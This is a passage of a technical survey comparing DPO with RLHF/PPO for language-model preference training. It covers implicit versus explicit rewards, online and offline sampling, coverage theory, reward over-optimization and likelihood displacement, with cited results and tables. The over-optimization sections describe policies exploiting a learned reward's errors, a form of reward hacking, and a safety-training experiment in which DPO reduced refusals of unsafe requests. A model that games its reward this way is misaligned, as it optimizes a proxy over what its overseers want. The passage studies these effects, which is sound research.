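To explain these results, Razin and colleagues worked out how a training step on one pair changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They assumed that training changes only the last layer and leaves the hidden states fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\; h_{\bar x,\bar y} \cdot \big(h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big)$$

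where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the weight that the loss gives to the pair. The reward of the new answer rises if its hidden state resembles that of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. The words themselves don't appear in the formula. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer should gain reward too.

The implicit reward changes in a more complicated way because the last layer of a language model has separate weights for every token in the vocabulary. The formula compares each token $a$ of the new answer with each token $b$ of the training answer, and multiplies the similarity of the hidden states before them by a coefficient:

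$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p - q + s$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. Here $p$ is the probability of $a$ at the position of $b$, $q$ is the probability of $b$ at the position of $a$, and $s$ measures how much the model's predictions at the two positions overlap.

Suppose the model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.4 each and "perhaps" 0.2 at both positions. Then $s$ is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2$, or 0.36. If the preferred training answer contains "yes", the coefficient for another "yes" is $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.56$, but for "certainly" it is $-0.44$. Raising the probability of "yes" lowers that of its synonym, since only one of them can fill the same place in the sentence. Rejected answers have the opposite effect, so making "no" less likely can make "nope" more likely. These effects can reverse the ranking of two paraphrases, which would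 explain an accuracy of 2%.

Razin and colleagues also prove a stricter result for one-token training answers. Here the competition between tokens affects the preferred and rejected answers equally and cancels out, so each step changes the last-layer weights of only those two tokens. If neither token in a test pair appeared in the training answers, the difference between their implicit rewards stays at zero throughout training. The implicit model's accuracy on such pairs is therefore exactly 50%, however informative the hidden states are. An explicit model trained on the same data can rank the new tokens correctly if the direction that best separates good from bad training answers also separates the new ones.

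Real training updates the whole network, and real answers have many tokens. The experiments updated every parameter and still showed the predicted pattern, so the theory seems to identify a real cause, though it can't predict how large the gap will be.

The team also checked two other differences between the models, using Llama-3.1-8B. The implicit reward depends on hidden states throughout the answer, whereas an ordinary explicit model uses only the last one. An explicit model that averaged all the hidden states was still less sensitive to wording than the implicit one. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap either.

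### Whether judging is easier than writing

Another explanation is that a policy has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than learning to judge them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* to explain why RLHF often produces better policies than offline DPO.

In theory, the extra stage of RLHF shouldn't help. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it trained on, and sampling new answers from the policy adds no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under ideal conditions, and Shi and colleagues derived that the two methods perform equally well when both networks are good enough.

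The experiments came out differently. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout so that any difference in results couldn't come from the optimizer. They trained the offline version on human preference pairs. For the online version, they first trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a new pair for DPO.

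With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version won by about 10 to 12 points, and this lead was roughly constant across different amounts of preference data. A round of online training even improved policies already trained with DPO on the human pairs. So the explicit reward model had learned something from the pairs that DPO had missed.

Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the preference pairs may be enough to learn the rule for judging but not the best policy. In a maze, an example they mention in passing, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right direction at every junction. RLHF learns the simple reward first and then looks only for a policy that is optimal for it, whereas offline DPO has to use the same pairs to pick a policy from a much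 larger set. If this is right, RLHF's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, or when there are enough pairs to determine the whole policy.

Two experiments tested whether online training still helps when judging a summary is not much easier than writing one. The first limited summaries to two words, which makes writing nearly as simple as judging, and the gain from online training fell to about 1 point. The second scored summaries by how many words they share, in order, with a human-written reference. Judging then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training gave no gain in this experiment. This result is weaker evidence, because a reward model that fails to learn the references would give poor labels, which alone could explain the missing gain.

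In tests by Swamy and colleagues, explicit reward models were the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by implicit ones without a reference model and then by DPO's own implicit reward. They attribute this to a policy being harder to learn than an explicit reward model.

Razin and colleagues dispute this last step. An implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high it is. Suppose the reference model produces a correct answer to a problem once in a trillion attempts. If training doubles the probability of every correct answer, the implicit reward ranks all of them above the wrong ones. The policy would still need about 500 billion attempts to produce one. More generally, they prove that an implicit reward can separate correct answers from wrong ones by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of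 $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. After training on 1,000 networks with ten points each, a 1-billion-parameter implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. Given one attempt per network, the implicit model produced no correct route for any training or test network.

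The two papers therefore conflict over why implicit rewards are less accurate, but not necessarily over why RLHF produces better policies, since Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may contribute to the difference between policies. They have the better evidence on accuracy. The Hamiltonian experiment shows that a model can learn to judge without learning to write, and their account also predicts that implicit models fail on new wording. However, the experiment used a task with an exact rule that both models learned almost perfectly, so it doesn't rule out that the difficulty of writing also reduces accuracy when the judgements are vaguer and the data are scarce.

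Very short answers would be a good test of the two explanations. The accuracy gap should nearly vanish for answers of one or two words if the difficulty of writing causes it, but should remain whenever the words are new if wording causes it. The agreement test favours wording, since its answers were short and the gap was enormous. The experiment with two-word summaries doesn't contradict this, because it measured how good the policies were, not how well their implicit rewards ranked unfamiliar words.

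### Whether the gap depends on model size

None of these studies went beyond 8 billion parameters.

| Study | Largest model | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 7 billion | Explicit lead on other datasets: 3.7 points for Gemma-2B, 1.4 for Gemma-7B, 3.2 for Mistral-7B |
| Razin and colleagues | 8 billion | Explicit models ahead on held-out and paraphrased chat at every size |
| Swamy and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Online training ahead across sizes, with no trend reported |

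The only sign of a trend is in the Gemma models, whose average gap on other datasets shrank by more than half between 2 and 7 billion parameters. But Mistral-7B, which is as large as the bigger Gemma, had nearly the same gap as the smaller one, so differences in pretraining may matter as much as size. Razin and colleagues also found that a gap can persist at 8 billion parameters. For all six models, the explicit reward model was more than 1 point ahead on both held-out and paraphrased chat in all three repetitions.

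The largest models trained with DPO are about 50 times bigger than this. The theory gives no reason to expect the gap to disappear at that size, because raising one token's probability lowers that of others in large and small models alike. Larger models might represent meaning better, but this would also help explicit reward models. The gap at hundreds of billions of parameters seems best treated as unknown.

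### Other uses of a separate reward model

An explicit reward model remains useful after the policy is trained. Developers can generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one that scores highest, to give users better answers or to select training data, as Meta did with Llama 3's reward model. An implicit reward can do this too, but scoring each answer requires running both the policy and the reference model. An explicit reward model can also be small. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as ones the same size as the policy, and that larger ones didn't help.

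Separating the reward from the policy also makes mistakes easier to correct. Engineers can test an explicit reward model on held-out pairs and look through the answers it overrates before any policy trains against it. If they find a fault, they can collect more comparisons and retrain only the reward model, although a policy that has already learned from the faulty scores needs retraining too. With DPO, the reward doesn't exist until the policy has trained, so fixing the reward means training the policy again. A separate reward model can still lead to poor results, because a policy that trains against it for too long can learn to exploit its errors (over-optimization).

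Adding an explicit reward model can improve DPO without PPO, at least for a small model. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback and then ran two rounds of iterative DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length, was 10.1% after the initial DPO. It rose to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from DPO's implicit reward.

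## Where the compared answers come from

As a policy changes during offline DPO, its answers resemble those in the stored pairs less and less. PPO avoids this by training on the policy's current answers, but DPO can do the same because its loss accepts labelled pairs from any source. Researchers can therefore keep the DPO loss fixed, vary the source of the answers, and estimate how much of PPO's advantage comes from training on current answers.

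### From offline to online DPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each version of DPO by the number of training steps, $s$, between updates of the model that generates the answers.

| Version | Who generates the answers | How often that model changes | Who labels the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The SFT model, other models or people | Never ($s = \infty$) | People or an automatic judge, before training |
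| Iterative | The policy from the end of the previous round | After each pass through the dataset | People or an automatic judge, between rounds |
| Semi-online | A recent copy of the policy | Every 5 to 100 steps in their experiments | An automatic judge, during training |
| Online | The current policy | Every step ($s = 1$) | An automatic judge, during training |

One step of online DPO works like this:

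1. The policy generates several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt become a pair. If the prompt is a mathematics problem, a program can check the answers instead. The pair then consists of a random correct answer and a random wrong one, and training skips the prompt if the answers are all correct or all wrong.
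3. The policy takes a gradient step on the DPO loss, and the updated policy generates the next batch.

The reference model can stay frozen throughout, or developers can replace it with a newer copy of the policy at each refresh.

Step 2 makes DPO less simple. People can't judge answers between gradient steps, so online DPO needs an automatic judge. Unless a program can check the answers, this usually means training an explicit reward model. Online DPO then uses three large networks, one fewer than PPO because it has no value network, and it has to generate text throughout training, which takes a lot of compute. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, point out that human labels cost much more than extra answers and that developers often order them in batches, which suits offline and iterative training. They propose generating many answers per prompt and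 paying for labels only on the most informative pairs.

### How an unseen answer gains probability

Coverage is the extent to which the training answers include the kinds of answer the policy may produce. The counterexample by Xu and colleagues, in which DPO moved probability to an answer no judge had seen, used a single comparison. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that the problem can remain even if the implicit reward is almost exactly right on all the answers in the data.

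Here is a numerical version of their argument. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model almost always gives answer 1 or answer 2, with equal probability. Answer 1 has a true reward 0.1 higher, so judges prefer it 52.5% of the time. Answer 3 is so rare that it never appears in the pairs.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 | Almost 0 |
| Best policy | 0.73 | 0.27 | Almost 0 |
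| Another policy with the same DPO loss | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Both of the lower rows make answer 1 about 2.7 times as likely as answer 2, so both have a margin of 0.1 and the same DPO loss, however many judgements we collect. In the last row, the implicit rewards of answers 1 and 2 are each about 0.05 lower than under the best policy. Comparing the two answers can't reveal this error, because it affects both equally. But the error moves 40% of the probability to an answer that nobody has judged.

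In RLHF, the KL penalty would lower the score of the policy in the last row. If the reference model gave answer 3 a probability of one in a million, the penalty would be about 0.49, nearly five times the difference in reward between answers 1 and 2. RLHF would therefore produce this policy only if the reward model scored answer 3 far above the others.

The example shows that the loss permits this outcome, but not that training produces it. Song and colleagues simulated a policy that could set the probability of each of 500 possible answers separately, with pairs that covered only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though their rewards could be arbitrarily bad. In another simulation, 100 answers shared 16 features, so learning about one answer also provided information about others. Both DPO and an online method raised the probability of the best answer,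 although the pairs did not include it.

Language models also share features between answers, but imperfectly. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) likewise found that contrastive training can shift probability to answers outside the data, and warned that those answers may be good or bad.

### How much coverage each method needs

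To measure coverage, Song and colleagues use the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over all prompts and answers, assuming that the answers in the pairs come from the reference model. Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant $C_{\text{global}}$ for every possible policy. Local coverage requires a limit, $C_{\text{local}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on answers from the reference model, each method falls short of the best achievable objective by at most an amount of order

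$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for RLHF}$$

They also prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. For RLHF, local coverage is enough because its policy can't move arbitrarily far from the reference model. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, no policy's average score can exceed the reference model's by more than $2R$. The reference model's KL penalty is zero, so a policy that does better on the whole objective can have a penalty of at most $2R$, which limits its KL divergence to $2R/\beta$. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward is not bounded.

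The theorem gives a reason to expect online methods to do better when the pairs lack variety, but it doesn't show how much better. Language models give every answer some probability, so global coverage technically holds, but the constant is enormous. For an answer with a log-probability of −50 under the reference model, the ratio could reach $e^{50}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The guarantee for RLHF can be weak too. With $R$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the KL divergence could be as high as 20, and the team acknowledges that policies with a limited KL divergence can still have exponentially large ratios. The bounds don't include the number of parameters, so they don't imply that a larger policy needs less coverage.

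The theory suggested hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which trains on the usual offline pairs but also has the policy generate fresh answers to compute a KL penalty. These answers need no labels or reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% with DPO to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. It also reduced the KL divergence by 40% and 29%, respectively. But HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's in earlier work, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better. Controlling drift therefore seems to recover only part of PPO's advantage.

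### Why fresh answers help

A team at Google DeepMind tested several explanations for the gap. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), they trained online and offline policies with the same loss, which removed PPO's value network and clipping from the comparison. They used IPO, a variant of DPO whose squared-error loss pulls the margin towards a fixed target, so training does not push the margin to grow without limit.

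A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced the human judges and relabelled four public datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The team trained the offline policy directly on these labels. For the online policy, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and then used it to judge new answers. The smaller preference model and both policies each had 770 million parameters.

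The online policies generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and their best results were better on all four tasks. The gap was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two tasks. The team tried many settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the online policies had the advantage of both fresh answers and an explicit preference model to label them.

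Tang and colleagues separated these advantages in a further experiment. They saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. This policy trained on the same answers and labels as the online one, in a different order, but on most tasks it did little better than ordinary offline training. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data brought offline training much closer to online training. The labels can't explain the remaining gap, which suggests that an answer is most useful when the policy is currently likely to produce it.

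Performance held steady when the team shuffled the data slightly and dropped only with heavier shuffling, so the order doesn't have to be exact. This is encouraging for iterative and semi-online DPO, which always train on slightly old answers.

An offline policy trained on pairs of answers from a fully trained online policy improved only slightly on the SFT model, even though those answers were much better than its own. It did better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, where training starts. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report in *Tülu 3*, the successor to Tülu 2, that DPO worked better on average when the pairs included the model's own answers than when other models had written all of them.

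Tang and colleagues also checked whether offline policies write worse answers because they rank answers poorly. These policies ranked pairs less accurately than the explicit preference models did, but the offline policies that ranked more accurately didn't write better answers. The online policies wrote the best answers, yet ranked the original pairs no better than chance. This is evidence against trying to improve a DPO policy by raising its ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset. The accuracy of a separate reward model may still matter, because online training relies on that model for its labels.

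Online training still had an advantage on most tasks when the team trained only on the better answer of each pair, so the contrastive loss wasn't the whole problem. With this loss, though, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so the order of the answers seems to matter mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of some of them.

### Whether larger policies close the gap

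Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same small preference model. For each size, they divided the best offline result by the best online result. The gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank slowly as the policies grew, but remained at 11 billion parameters. They couldn't tell whether it would keep shrinking or level off.

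Size made a bigger difference with the shuffled data. On two of the three tasks, going from 770 million to 11 billion parameters closed much of the gap between shuffled and online training, while the Chatbot Arena results were unclear. Larger policies may depend less on receiving answers in the right order, but still need the right answers in the dataset. If that continues at larger sizes, iterative DPO with occasional refreshes could come close to online training. However, the shuffled data had an unrealistic advantage because they included answers from every stage of a completed online run.

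The trend may not hold for much larger models. The team trained larger policies with smaller batches and fewer steps to save computation. They also expect a larger preference model to improve the online results and widen the gap again. A 405-billion-parameter policy is about 37 times as large as their biggest one.

### Online DPO against GRPO

The comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues is closer to current practice. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and trained it with offline, semi-online and online DPO. They also trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is related to PPO but replaces the value network with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that average.

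For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with a known solution. For open-ended requests, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters scored answers to 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. In the offline runs, a fixed copy of the starting model generated the answers, and the same program or reward model labeled them. So unlike the main comparison by Tang and colleagues, this one changed only how recent a version of the model generated the answers.

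The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, Math500 and held-out problems from NuminaMath. It also gives scores on two open-ended benchmarks, AlpacaEval (corrected for answer length) and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
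| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about 56% of online DPO's gain on Math500, but 24% on AlpacaEval. In mathematics, refreshing the answers every 100 steps matched online training. On open-ended requests, refreshing them every 5 or 10 steps gave most of the benefit, though with a noticeable loss on Arena-Hard at 10 steps.

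Online DPO and GRPO performed roughly equally well. Their differences in mathematics were within the margin of error. On open-ended requests, online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval and GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge, but online DPO scored higher on both when the judge was an older version of GPT-4. The choice of optimizer seems to matter little, at least for this model, when both methods train on fresh answers with the same rewards.

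Online DPO training often diverged suddenly until the team adjusted an optimizer setting, and on open-ended requests it was too unstable to use with refreshes every 100 steps. In mathematics, answers sometimes collapsed to very short ones when the reference model stayed frozen. Answers to open-ended requests grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the team used a length-corrected reward to choose among saved versions of the policy. The experiments also used only one starting model.

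### When fresh answers matter most

Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh answers help more when the reference model rarely produces the best answers. In one artificial task, the shortest answers earned the highest reward, but the reference model rarely produced them. PPO learned more slowly there when it trained on older samples, and online DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO. In another task, the highest reward went to answers of average length, which the reference model often produced. The age of the samples then made almost no difference, and all the methods performed similarly.

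They argue that sampling and contrast have separate benefits. Sampling adds new answers to the training data, and the DPO loss quickly shifts probability from the worse of these answers to the better. This is why online DPO can beat PPO, though they caution that it won't always.

Fresh answers may still matter for a very large model, even though its SFT version already gives good answers much of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also a capable model before training, yet it gained far more from online than from offline DPO. The benefit depends on how likely the model already is to give the answers that a particular reward model scores highest, and even a strong model can be unlikely to give them.

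Mistral, a French AI company, uses online DPO in released models. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, describe models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, the current policy generates two answers at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the sampling somewhat less random than the model's own probabilities. A pairwise reward model then reads both answers together and estimates the probability $p$ that the first is better. Instead of declaring a winner, the loss gives weight to both possible verdicts. If $m$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards, this amounts to

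$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-m)$$

before Mistral's further rescaling. Unlike the ordinary DPO loss on a single judgement, this one is lowest at a finite margin, which removes one reason for the margin to keep growing.

Online sampling also helps Mistral correct faults specific to the model. Some answers repeat themselves endlessly, and the training process automatically marks these as the losers. Offline pairs from other models would rarely contain the same fault, so they would give DPO few examples of it to learn from.

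According to Liu and colleagues, online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or offline DPO, but they give no figures. They trained their reasoning models with GRPO, then used online DPO to improve conversation. The online DPO stage substantially raised chat scores for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The smallest model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, though it did better in Mistral's own human evaluations. Online DPO is therefore practical in a commercial model, but they did not run PPO for comparison.

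### Sampling or the implicit reward

Some experiments vary one possible cause of the gap between DPO and PPO while holding the other fixed, though none divides the gap into exact shares. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the source of the labels the same but had the model generate new answers during training, which added 5 points on Math500, 23 on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. Replacing online DPO with GRPO changed these scores by less than 4 points, and not always in GRPO's favour. For that model, offline DPO's disadvantage came mostly from using old answers and little from the optimizer.

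Lin and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-2B, which kept the sampling similar and changed the labels, supports the opposite conclusion. About three quarters of the gain from iterative DPO depended on labeling the new answers with an explicit reward model instead of the implicit reward.

These results are compatible because the two causes interact. Fresh answers help a lot when a reliable judge labels them, but only a little when the policy's own implicit reward does. A good reward model is also of limited use if it only labels old answers. Sampling is probably the larger cause of the gap when good labels are available, while the implicit reward's main weakness is that it is inaccurate on new answers. Developers can address both problems without PPO by combining iterative or online DPO with an explicit reward model. Meta did something similar with Llama 3, gathering fresh preference data between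 rounds of DPO.

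## What goes wrong when training continues too long

The longer a policy trains on a learned reward, the more it picks up that reward's mistakes. Past some point, its answers get worse even though the training objective keeps improving. This over-optimization affects both PPO and DPO. DPO also has its own problem, likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answers lose probability during training. This can happen because DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the preferred and rejected answers.

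### Over-optimizing an explicit reward model

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing how good the answers are, and asking people at every stage of training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with Ouyang and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy using PPO without a KL penalty. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

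The team measured how far the policy had moved as $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. These formulas fit the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how quickly quality improves, and $b$ sets how quickly over-optimization reduces that improvement. For reinforcement learning, $a$ was almost the same for all proxy sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew.

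The first formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so a small change in $b$ has a large effect. If $a$ is 1, for example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. With a larger reward model, the policy can therefore train further before quality drops. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

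The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If this holds at larger sizes, PPO shouldn't over-optimize faster just because the policy has hundreds of billions of parameters, and the quality of the reward model would set the limit. But two policy sizes are weak evidence. The gold model, the proxies and the policies also all came from the GPT-3 family, and human judgement may be harder for a proxy to imitate than the gold model was.

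Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. They did not test collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model between rounds, but they derived a gain from their formula. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of $d$, and $a$ and $b$ stay constant, the final gold score rises by $b\,d \log k$. In the example with $b$ at 0.5, four rounds would raise the score at the old peak from 1.36 to 3.24.

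### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO policies over-optimize even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant that stops training on a pair once its margin passes a threshold. For each loss, they tried seven values of $\beta$, which controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

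With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When $\beta$ let the model move far from the reference model, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after only a quarter of the first epoch, so even one full epoch can be too long.

Larger models were less prone to over-optimization. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimization with IPO. The smaller models' implicit rewards also tracked answer length more closely. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent win rate from declining.

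This seems to conflict with the finding that policy size hardly matters under PPO. The likely explanation is that a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so enlarging the policy enlarges the reward model as well. The trend is encouraging for DPO at very large sizes, but it comes from only three sizes of one model family. Rafailov and colleagues say they lacked the compute to test larger models.

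They also found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits DPO's win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the formula's good fit doesn't show that PPO and DPO over-optimize for the same reason.

Developers can't easily tell from the training statistics when to stop. Neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate among models of the same size. Developers therefore have to generate answers at several points during training and have them judged, which makes DPO a little less simple.

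### When preferred answers become less likely

In the earlier worked example, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss fell to 0.313 in both cases. In the first, the preferred answer's log-probability rose from −50 to −45. In the second, the preferred answer fell from −50 to −55 and the rejected one from −48 to −63, making them about 150 times and 3 million times less likely, respectively. Any single long answer has so little probability that losing it hardly matters. The concern is that the same update also lowers the probability of many similar answers, so other answers must become more likely.

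A drop in the probability of the preferred answers isn't always harmful. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on those answers before DPO begins, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as the preferred answers lost probability, and declined only after the drop became large.

The harm from displacement depends on which answers gain probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They showed that catastrophic displacement can occur even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words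 that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained.

The cause lies in the last layer, where a token's raw score is the dot product of its weight vector $W_z$ and the hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, the preferred answer's weight vector minus the rejected answer's, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out.

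Suppose the vectors have two entries, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at $(-1, 0)$, "Never" at $(-1.2, 1)$ and "Yes" at $(1, 0)$. The direction from "Never" to "No" is $(0.2, -1)$. A step in this direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in proportion to −0.2, −1.24 and +0.2. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

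$$H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two answers in a pair similarly. The team trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with different scores. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the effect.

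In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) explain displacement through the gradients instead. They show that the loss is $\pi(y_w \mid x)/\pi(y_l \mid x)$ times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability as to the preferred answer's. In the worked example, this ratio rises from about 0.14 before training to about 3,000, whether the preferred answer's probability rises or both probabilities fall. They conclude that DPO increasingly just suppresses rejected answers, which also lowers the probability of preferred answers that share words with them.

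However, the imbalance comes from measuring absolute probabilities. The gradient always pushes equally hard on the log-probabilities of the two answers. The overlap between the answers therefore seems to be the more important part of the explanation, which is consistent with the similarity score.

### A model that learned to refuse less

Razin and colleagues also tested displacement in safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and had each model generate two answers to each prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the answers, with refusals preferred to compliance. Training on these pairs with DPO lowered the refusal rate when it should have raised it, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drop was similar on held-out prompts.

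For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO was training the model to raise the probability of one refusal relative to another. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal made refusals in general less likely. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length) increased refusals instead.

This complicates the case for training on a model's own answers, because two answers from a well-trained model may be nearly the same. Yan and colleagues report that displacement is milder when the pairs come from the model being trained, but the safety experiment shows that using such pairs isn't enough if the two answers don't differ in the quality that matters. A larger model that already behaves well could produce even more near-identical pairs, although these experiments stopped at 8 billion parameters.

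### Changing the loss

Researchers have proposed many changes to the DPO loss, each meant to fix a particular fault. In the table, $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the log-ratios between policy and reference model for the preferred and rejected answers, and $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the answers' lengths in tokens.

| Method | Loss on one pair | What it is meant to fix |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma\big(\beta(u_w - u_l)\big)$ | – |
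| DPO with a likelihood term | $-\log \sigma\big(\beta(u_w - u_l)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ | Preferred answers losing probability |
| Length-normalized DPO | $-\log \sigma\big(\beta(u_w/n_w - u_l/n_l)\big)$ | Extra weight on long answers |
| SimPO | $-\log \sigma\big(\tfrac{\beta}{n_w} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \tfrac{\beta}{n_l} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\big)$ | Length, and the gap between the reward and what the model actually generates |
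| IPO | $\big(u_w - u_l - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Margins that keep growing |
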